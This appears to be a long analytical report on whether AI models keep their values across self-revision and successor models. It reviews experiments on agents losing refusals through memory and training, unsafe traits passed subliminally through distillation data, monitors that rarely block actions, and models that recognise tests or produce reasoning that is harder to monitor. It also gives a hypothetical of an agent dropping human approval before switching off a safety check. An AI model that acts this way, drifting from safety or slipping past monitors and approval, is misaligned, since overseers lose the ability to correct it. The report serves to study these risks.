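Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift directly in *SAHOO*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, 63 programming problems, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The model revised each answer for up to 20 cycles, each time with comments on its previous attempt. Here too, only the prompt changed from one cycle to the next.

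Their Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the model's first answer to the same question. It adds up four differences, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The first term uses a numerical representation of each answer's meaning, and the second compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The structure term covers features such as length and the use of lists, and the vocabulary term covers how often each word appears. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44 in a small trial, using human judgements of which answers had drifted.

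The average index was 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness, all below the threshold. Quality scores rose by 18.3%, 16.8% and 3.8% respectively. Programming and mathematics had no rule violations, such as invalid code. Truthfulness, the closest of the three to a value, improved least and had 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence.

We can learn little about a model's values from the index alone. Changing "failed" to "passed" in a long safety report could reverse the reported result of a brake inspection, but the index would be close to zero. If the model instead rewrote a short paragraph as a long list with the same message, and the four differences were 0.2, 0.35, 1 and 0.5 in the order of the formula, the index would be 0.45, which is enough to raise the alarm.

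The averages are also low partly because a run was supposed to stop once its index passed the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the obvious control, the same revisions without monitoring, and say only that drift would probably have been higher. Some of their figures also conflict. They report that 27.5% of tasks settled on a stable answer, and elsewhere that 91.5% did. The experiment gives some evidence that a model can revise its answers repeatedly without breaking simple, checkable rules, but very little evidence about whether the model's aims survive.

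### Agents that got worse

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found much more deterioration in agents that learned from their own work. One agent, which used the large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, solved programming tasks for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. When Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without those notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

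The weights were the same in both conditions, so the notes caused the difference, but it is less clear how. They may have taught the agent to put finishing the job first, or a page of programming advice may just have made every request look like a programming exercise. A control with equally long but irrelevant notes would help separate these explanations. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as references and think for itself, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%.

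In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past successes and failures for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose what had worked before, at the expense of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent, whose past patients had liked being reassured, suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without the histories, none of the models did anything unsafe, which is good evidence that the histories caused the behavior. But the researchers invented the histories, so the test can't show how often an agent would build up such a memory by itself.

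They also followed one customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, the closest any of these experiments comes to observing goal drift during a long job. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable through round 50 but had abruptly become much less safe by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds led to high ratings. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have reported that the agent was stable. With only one agent and ten test requests, the timing may have been luck, but the mechanism is plausible.

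Retraining the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had set themselves programming problems and learned from solving them. All of them responded less safely to harmful requests after the training. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety fell bit by bit, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

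An agent can also become less safe even when its memory and weights stay the same. In one case, an automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organise an agent's work on programming tasks. The search settled on a procedure that made three attempts and combined them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nobody had rewarded harm. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, so it favoured working code for contacting an attacker's server over a less detailed, harmless simulation.

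Shao and colleagues also found that agents often wrote insecure tools and later reused them, with unsafe results in 65.5% of tests on average. But that test didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves, so the result is evidence of carelessness rather than drift.

Experience can make agents more cautious as well as less. Pu and colleagues describe a study of a web agent whose weights stayed fixed while its memories varied. The agent became more willing to act unsafely when it had memories of completing harmless tasks. Memories of refusing made it safer, but also made it refuse reasonable requests. So a developer could make the agent more or less cautious by choosing its memories carefully, but perhaps couldn't get the balance right.

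These agents didn't build successors. Pu and colleagues report one experiment, by Roesner and Kohno, in which later versions of a system did inherit a fault. The system, Hyperagents, has one agent that rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters included tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. The first agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks. Presumably the clean tasks gave the system no reason to remove it.

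### Traits hidden in training data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that doesn't seem to mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the basic experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and punctuation, and train a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may be much more likely than before to choose a cat. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies could also pass from teacher to student.

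The original explanation applies only if the teacher and student started from the same weights. In a simplified version, suppose a small change δ to those weights gave the teacher its love of cats. On any list of numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A small training step towards imitating the teacher changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and δ is proportional to the squared length of Jδ, which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to δ, whatever the data is about. This doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear.

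Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights, but not when they retrained all the weights. Even with LoRA, the effect was weak if the added set was too small or too large. They didn't see it in Llama 3.1. In a model that did show it, a preference for eagles passed on but a preference for dolphins didn't.

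It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, the teacher model had a strong preference for wolves, and the students were versions of a model called Qwen. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. The table shows how often the students mentioned them after training, for one LoRA size.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
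|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The ChatGPT prompt was a single sentence that identified the model only as ChatGPT, a helpful assistant created by OpenAI. A student trained with that prompt chose wolves almost every time when tested with it, but almost never when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That seems right, but an inspector could find a trait that depends on the prompt more worrying than one that always shows, because a test with the wrong prompt would miss it.

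Researchers disagree about how closely related the two models have to be. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. When an OLMo model with a preference for cats trained a Qwen model, the student chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, the order or content of early training data, or model size or design. Part of the difference may be because some students in the second paper learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which carry more information than the words the teacher chose.

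Ordinary language seems to carry a model's preferences and biases better than numbers do. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference could pass through faithful paraphrases of other text, even when the text argued against that preference. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which a set of concise answers carried biases between different families of models. None of the defences tested could reliably detect the biases in the data.

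Models can also pass on traits more serious than a preference for certain animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student agents on cleaned-up records of an unsafe teacher's work, and the students still picked up unsafe behaviour. The cleaning itself may have passed it on. Suppose a teacher is reckless with files, and a filter removes every record in which it deleted one. Each remaining record is harmless, but which records are missing depends on the teacher's recklessness. A reviewer could approve every record and still miss this pattern. The researchers couldn't establish whether the unsafe behaviour was transferred this way.

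This matters because developers often train one model on the output of another, and a system building its own successor would probably do the same, quite possibly starting from its own weights. In that case, even a thorough review of the training data can't show what the successor has inherited, so someone has to test the successor too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough.

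Researchers can also examine how the student's weights changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits without access to the training data, by comparing the change with directions inside the original model that correspond to particular words. The method might work well for "wolf" but badly for a willingness to deceive people in unusual circumstances, which no single word describes.

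In principle, subliminal learning could help preserve good values as well as spread bad ones. The argument about weights applies to any small difference between teacher and student, so a teacher that cared about people might pass some of that on through lists of numbers. But the method is too unreliable to depend on, since it transmitted a preference for eagles but not one for dolphins.

### Why the results disagree

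Stroganov's models kept most of their stated values for up to 101 rounds, while one agent tested by Shao and colleagues lost nearly half its refusals in three rounds. The results are compatible because the experiments changed and measured different things.

Stroganov's models could rewrite their prompts any number of times, but the same weights wrote every new prompt. If a prompt left out honesty, the model could put it back in the next round. Retraining removes this protection because it changes the model that starts the next round. Notes from past work fall between prompt rewriting and retraining. They changed the behaviour of Shao and colleagues' coding agent without changing its weights, but a developer who noticed could delete them.

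The agents that got worse were also learning from success at some task, such as fixing code or earning high ratings. Stroganov's models instead judged their own drafts, with no outside score, and could stop when they found a draft good enough. This may be the most important difference, because learning from a score can lead a system to drop whatever doesn't raise it. It also makes Stroganov's results a poor guide to an AI transition in which developers compete to build the most capable system.

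The experiments also differ in method. Stroganov studied stated values by reading what models wrote about themselves, while Shao and colleagues studied values revealed in action by watching what agents did. A researcher could easily combine the two by asking the coding agent, with its notes in place, to describe its values. The agent would quite likely still write that it cared about honesty and avoiding harm. If so, Stroganov's method would have found stability in Shao and colleagues' experiment too.

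Refusals aren't a perfect measure of values either. An agent may stop refusing harmful requests because it has lost a habit, without its values changing, and one that refuses everything may not care about people at all. The models may also have recognised some of the questions as tests. Still, an agent that helps attackers because it has lost a habit does as much damage as one that helps them on purpose.

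The experiments are also hard to compare by length. Pu and colleagues list studies of self-improving systems that ran for 15 edits, two cycles of training or 100 rounds of search, and point out that these are different units. None is long compared with what a system might go through if it rebuilt itself thousands of times. If we generously count all of GPT-4o's 101 edits as independent successes, the same calculation as for clean trials gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 3% per edit.

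### A successor more capable than its judge

In all these experiments, the judges could understand what they were judging. Stroganov's models compared answers from copies of themselves. Shao and colleagues used other AI systems as judges and, for some tests, people, but anyone can see that deep breathing is the wrong treatment for a gunshot wound. In the studies of subliminal learning, the researchers mostly counted how often a student named an animal, which would have been just as easy if the student had been much more capable than its teacher.

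None of the studies tests a successor much more capable than its judge, the case that matters most for the AI transition. Pu and colleagues also find little evidence about whether systems that revise their own method of improvement and then use the revised method continue to respect human goals. The two gaps are related because a system that gets better at improving itself is the kind most likely to become much more capable than its judges.

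Researchers could study a version of this problem now by having a weak model approve each member of a line of increasingly capable successors. A much stronger model, which the weak one couldn't consult, would judge the same successors separately. Comparing the two sets of judgments would show how much the weak model missed and whether it missed more as the successors became more capable. It would not show whether the same pattern held for successors more capable than any available judge.

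## What AI developers' records show

AI companies already use their models to help build new ones, so their records are evidence about real successors, not just experimental ones. The companies publish fairly detailed figures on how much of this work the models do, but much less on whether values stay the same from one model to the next. Outsiders can check little of what is published about values.

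### How much of the work Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5.

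Anthropic later said, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Rai adds in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude runs experiments, generates training data and automates safety audits.

Those other jobs probably affect a successor's values more than writing code does. Claude could influence its successor's values more by writing 1% of the training examples than by writing nearly all the code that moves data between computers. The 26% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases. The experiments on subliminal learning also suggest that reading the examples wouldn't always reveal what they pass on.

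The figure is also uncertain because of how Anthropic compiled it, from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. Distinguishing between collaborating and leading also requires judgement. If Claude really led 20% of the work and collaborated on another 70%, a rater who wrongly counted one in twelve of the collaborative tasks as led by Claude would report about 26%. But an error of that size couldn't explain a rise from less than 1%, unless the rater had also become more generous since February.

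### An outside check on speed

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which contributed mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone.

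Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be right, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for training runs to finish. But the staff figure came partly from informal polls, and METR found such self-reports hard to interpret.

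This means that developers have less time to check each successor, though none of it is evidence that values are drifting. If a gain in ability that used to take a year now takes six months, a three-month audit takes up half of the interval instead of a quarter.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

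That is a reasonable argument for keeping training methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding test results about a model's values. A competitor who learned that a model had lied in 3% of tests would be no closer to training a better one. The tests may need to stay private so that later models don't learn to recognise them, but a company can publish scores without the questions.

METR has also disagreed with how Anthropic assesses its own risks. In May, METR (2026) wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic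 risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

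These disagreements are about speed, for which there are at least benchmark scores and dates. People would probably disagree more about whether a model had kept its predecessor's values.

### Comparing one release with the next

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the model and the tests it went through. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compares the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 did better on most measures of alignment. It followed Anthropic's written principles more closely, resisted misuse better and took fewer risky actions on its own initiative. It also made things up less often and flattered users less.

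A few measures got slightly worse. Sonnet 5 was somewhat easier to lead astray with a harmful system prompt, or by writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. These regressions are small, but they are relevant to drift because they concern how well good behaviour holds up when someone tries to undermine it. A model can behave better in ordinary use while becoming easier to push into causing harm, and an average of the two changes would hide this.

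In tests of hacking-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Suppose an old model receives 100 malicious requests and 100 legitimate ones. It helps with 20 of the malicious requests and refuses five of the legitimate ones. If its successor helps with five malicious requests and refuses 20 legitimate ones, it is more cautious but makes just as many mistakes, and it may be no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A developer who published only the refusals of malicious requests could present this as a large improvement.

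Newer models aren't always better aligned. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 less well aligned than some recent, more capable Claude models. It also found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in behavioural tests of alignment. Some of Mythos 5's responses to people talking about suicide and self-harm were worse than before, and Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the system prompt of its chat service while it worked on a fix in training. That was sensible, but changing the system prompt doesn't change the weights, so a successor trained on output that the model produced under a different prompt might still pick up the fault.

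Sonnet 5 follows Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's product line, but other Claude models may have written more of its code or training data, so comparing the two also may not show how values pass from a model to one it helped build. Some of those other models may never have been released. METR describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. To trace values from one model to the next, outsiders would need to know which models helped build which, and what each contributed.

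A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" so far "by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Suppose an old model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, causing $1,000 of damage each time. A more capable successor does so in only one task out of 100,000, but causes $100,000 of damage each time. The average damage per task rises from $0.10 to $1, even though the successor misbehaves a tenth as often.

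Scores for two models are comparable if both models were given the same tests under the same conditions, and if the tests still measure the same thing. Matching the tests and conditions is fairly easy, because a developer can run the old model on the new tests. Ensuring that the tests still measure the same thing is harder, because the successor may be better at recognising when it is being tested. Developers may also have trained the successor to do better on the behaviours being tested. They could keep some tests out of training, but they would also have to avoid using those tests to decide which model to release.

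A fairer comparison would start two lines of development from the same model. Pu and colleagues recommend such "paired continuations", with matched budgets, to test whether a new method of improvement caused a change. A developer could use them to study values by continuing one line with the old method and the other with the new one, then having an independent evaluator give both the same tests. This is expensive with frontier models because it means training a model that the developer may not want. But a developer could do it on a small scale before trusting an AI to redesign the training process.

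### Failures caught and failures missed

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. This is good evidence that a developer can notice a worse successor and hold it back, even at some commercial cost. But it is almost no evidence about how many such problems developers miss, because problems nobody notices don't get reported.

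A method biologists use to count fish can estimate how many faults were missed. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if the teams' findings are independent, it probably found about half of all the faults, which means there are about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so they missed about five. But if some faults are hard for everyone to find, as some inputs were hard for every version of a program, the true number is higher. The estimate would be useless if the model hid its aims from both teams.

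Anthropic's monitoring figures have a similar gap. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A rate this low could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor rarely noticed when they did.

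A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. So people see roughly one transcript in every one or two million by this route. No company could have people read them all, but a good filter would send them the worst cases. Anthropic could test the filter by adding transcripts of known sabotage and counting how many reach a person.

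Monitoring can also become less informative from one model to the next. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that writing for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Suppose a model and its successor each form a bad plan 20 times in a test, and monitors catch 80% of the first model's plans but only 50% of the successor's. The developer would count 16 bad plans for the first model and 10 for the successor, and might conclude that the successor's values had improved when only the monitors' success rate had changed.

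### Drift during long jobs

Tests before release can't detect changes in values that happen afterwards. In a hypothetical case, an agent spends six months improving a company's training software. It keeps notes, reads other agents' notes and gets more computing time when its experiments finish quickly. In the first month, it asks a person before switching off a safety check that slows things down. Somebody always says yes, so in the third month it writes down that asking is unnecessary. In the sixth month, a new agent reads that note and treats it as company policy. Tallam worries about this kind of gradual drift through memory.

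The possibility is worth taking seriously because the customer-service agent that learned from one good rating to grant refunds changed in much the same way, and agents that do research have more influence on their successors than agents that handle refunds. A large group of agents could also spread a bad habit quickly through shared notes. If they wrote training data as well, the habit might get into the next model's weights, and deleting the notes would no longer remove it.

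There are also reasons to expect less trouble. Unchanged weights should help keep an agent stable, as they seem to have done for the models that rewrote their own prompts. A company can restart an agent with an empty memory, and has a commercial reason to do so when the agent begins to behave oddly. Most jobs are also much shorter than six months. Anthropic says it designed its monitoring partly to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents, though the number of blocked actions doesn't measure how well this works. A developer could check more directly by giving the same awkward decisions to an agent at the end of a long job and to a fresh copy with no notes. If their answers differed, the developer would know that experience had changed the agent, and could then ask whether the fresh copy accepted the first agent's reasons for its answers.

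### Safety cases and repairs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Nuclear plant operators have long had to produce them. Requiring one before training makes more sense than waiting until release, because a company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and by then the model may have helped train its successor.

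A safety case for values would have to spell out steps that developers now leave vague. If a company argued that a new model would keep its predecessor's values because it had passed the same tests, a critic could ask whether the model had recognised the tests as tests. METR's review in May illustrates why this helps. Because Anthropic had set out its evidence, METR could accept the conclusion and still explain why that evidence didn't support it. But a safety case can't supply evidence that nobody has, and a company that wants to start training has an incentive to find its own argument convincing.

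AI systems may also help to correct values. In an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, automated researchers repaired ten alignment failures that the study had targeted. This is encouraging because the number of automated researchers, unlike the number of human researchers, could grow as fast as the number of AI systems that need checking. It also means that it isn't bad in itself for AI systems to do a larger share of the work of building their successors.

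But repairing a known fault is easier than discovering an unknown one. An AI that can repair every fault it is shown may still miss others, and if it shares a fault, it may not regard it as one. Repairs also need to last, and Pu and colleagues cite another survey that found little evidence on repairs that carry over to later systems.

### How much human correction remains

So far, people have checked and corrected models between generations. Developers watch the scores in their system cards and retrain models that do badly, so good scores are weaker evidence that values persist without correction. Similarly, a year without an accident doesn't show how good a self-driving car is unless you also know how often its safety driver took over. For AI models, the equivalent would be publishing how often people had to correct a successor during development and how serious the faults were.

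Human correction may also become harder to sustain. The Decoder reports that human review of code is already the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position, with competitors close behind, has a strong reason to let AI do more of the review.

Anthropic has taken some steps to slow development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a 30 November essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had not said how to keep the regulators themselves in check.

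The length of the wait matters. The three unreleased models that METR describes finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. After a 14-day wait, each could have helped with much of the work on the next, but after a 90-day wait, the July model could have started work only once the second had finished training. A longer wait is useful only if people have tests worth running in the meantime. The present rule also exempts safety work, which is understandable because a new model may be the best tool for finding faults, but a model with bad values could also do the most to hide those values while doing safety work.

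The record is also short. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February, so only models trained since then had a predecessor that led much of the research. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that all three of the unreleased models kept the values they were meant to have. If they did, the same rule used for a development method with an unbroken record gives a 4/5 chance that the next model would keep them too. That figure assumes that Anthropic will build the next model in the same way, with people doing as much of the checking.

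## Human history, and whether digital minds would differ

Human societies have been passing values from one generation to the next for far longer than AI companies have, and those values have changed a great deal. But people die, can't copy themselves and can't read each other's minds. AIs may differ in all of these ways, so human history may be a poor guide to what will happen to AIs' values.

### Three historical cases

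Britain was one of the leading slave-trading nations of the eighteenth century. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. The philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition in his book *What We Owe the Future* to illustrate how decisions can shape the lives of later generations, according to Earthbound Report's *What We Owe the Future by William MacAskill* (2022).

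Whether people's aims changed depends on why abolition happened. In one explanation, Quaker campaigners deserve much of the credit. Another review, Bayesian Investor's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), calls the evidence about what would have happened without them fairly weak. It favours Joseph Henrich's explanation that most of the pressure came from cultural changes centuries earlier, which had attracted Protestants to universal rules. If Henrich is right, the abolitionists were applying an old aim to people their ancestors had left out, which is close to an endorsed change. If the Quakers made the difference, a small group gave the country an aim it might never have had otherwise.

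Attitudes to lending changed just as much. Medieval Christians considered it a grave sin to charge interest, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied notorious moneylenders a Christian burial. Few Christians now object to an ordinary mortgage, although their Bibles still contain the passages that medieval preachers quoted against interest. The aim may have survived while only the means changed. If the ban was meant to stop the rich from exploiting desperate neighbours, it made less sense once people were borrowing to buy houses. But people may also have wanted credit and justified it afterwards.

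The Franciscans, an order of Catholic friars, have kept their stated aims for eight centuries. The pope approved the Rule of their founder, Francis of Assisi, in 1223, and friars still promise to follow it. It forbids them to accept money, directly or through somebody else. Francis expected people to explain the Rule away, so shortly before he died in 1226 he dictated a testament telling the friars not to add interpretations to it. In 1230 Pope Gregory IX ruled that the testament wasn't binding, and that a donor's agent could hold money and spend it on what the friars needed.

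The Rule survived word for word, but its aim only in part. The friars still lived much more simply than most people, but they argued for a century about whether that was enough, and in 1318 inquisitors had four friars who wanted a stricter reading burned at the stake. The Franciscans are also unusual in having lasted. Many orders and charities with equally determined founders have disappeared, so we can't judge from the survivors how often aims last.

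MacAskill thinks values tend to be easy to change early on and harder later. His example is Chinese philosophy, in which several schools competed until Confucianism became dominant for centuries. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this claim contentious, and a few examples can't establish it. Even if it is true, a school can stay dominant while its followers change their minds about what it requires.

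### Why governments haven't lasted

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) discuss four reasons why governments have been unstable, though they don't claim the list is complete. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove all four.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious reason that past regimes and their values did not last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years when Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign intervention, unless it met aliens. No world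 government has ever existed, but technology has made one possible only recently, so its absence is weak evidence that there will never be one.

Ageing and death are another cause, because a ruler's successor may have different views. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged, so this cause may matter less than expected. AIs wouldn't age, and exact copies kept in several places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

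Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end if a civilisation had invented everything important. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help a rival catch up.

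The last cause is internal rebellion. A coup usually needs the army to join it, or at least not to resist. AI soldiers that shared the government's goals would resist, and rebels without an army would be hopelessly outmatched.

These arguments all require AIs that reliably have the goals their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this but think people could probably solve the problem with enough time and effort. They expect that if people build powerful AIs without solving it, misaligned AIs will end up in control and ordinary human politics will not return.

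### Keeping an exact record

An AI government could record its goals much more accurately than any past government. Computers store information as distinct symbols, so a damaged symbol can be restored exactly if enough information remains elsewhere to work out what it was. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the symbol that appears in most of them.

Suppose there are three copies of a record, and each has a 0.001 chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

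3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

Two extra copies therefore make an error more than 300 times less likely. With five copies in total, the chance of an error falls to about one in 100 million. More efficient codes achieve similar reliability without storing so many full copies.

The same method works for calculations. Several machines can do each part of a calculation separately and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion doubles the hardware needed. Because so little extra hardware is required, random hardware faults probably won't cause much drift in AIs.

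But the errors have to be independent. If there is also a 0.0001 chance of a fire that destroys all three copies, the fire is over 30 times as likely as a corrupted majority. Finnveden and colleagues recommend keeping copies in many different places, so that only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all. Spreading copies out doesn't protect against a bad update sent to every site.

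The more basic limit is that error correction preserves the record of a goal but doesn't determine how to interpret it in situations its writers never imagined. Suppose an institution has to ensure that civilisation always makes its decisions democratically, and a woman makes a thousand digital copies of herself before an election. The institution's founding document could survive with every symbol intact and still not settle whether she should have one vote or a thousand and one.

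Finnveden and colleagues accept that digital error correction can't prevent changes that arise when a system processes information correctly. An AI has to keep learning to act competently, and if its goals are not separate from the rest of its thinking, what it learns may change them. This kind of drift matters most here because it can happen without any component failing.

### Consulting stored minds

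We can't tell what the writers of the Bible would have thought about new technologies, because they didn't write down enough of their views. If people learn to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, an institution might avoid this problem by storing its founders' minds and asking them. Otherwise, it could store an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

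Whenever a new question arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a judgement. The copy wouldn't have had centuries to drift, but the briefing might change its views. Someone from 1226 would have to learn a lot before she could judge a dispute about copied voters, and whoever chose the facts could influence her answer.

To reduce this influence, the institution could brief many copies separately, giving each the arguments in a different order, and then let them discuss the question. If the order determined their conclusions, that would be a sign of drift. The institution could also give a less informed copy a faithful summary of what a better informed copy had decided. It would be another sign of drift if the less informed copy was confident that the other had broken a rule it never wanted broken. Both checks are practical versions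 of the test for endorsed change.

They might not work for very difficult questions. Tomasik doubts that a human mind, or even a group of them, could form sensible opinions about policy for a galaxy-wide network of much faster and better informed computations. The copies might also never agree. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could then choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and keep the troublesome argument away from its AIs in future. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophy, and perhaps technological progress as well.

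That might keep the values stable, but it would also prevent changes that people would endorse. For example, a medieval government that had used this method successfully would still refuse to bury moneylenders today.

The AIs that do the institution's ordinary work could drift too. The institution could frequently reset them to a state it had already tested, and have less experienced AIs supervise any that needed long memories. A majority vote among AIs with slightly different backgrounds would remove random drift, though not a tendency they all shared. Some of these measures could be cruel if the AIs had morally important experiences.

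### Enforcing the result

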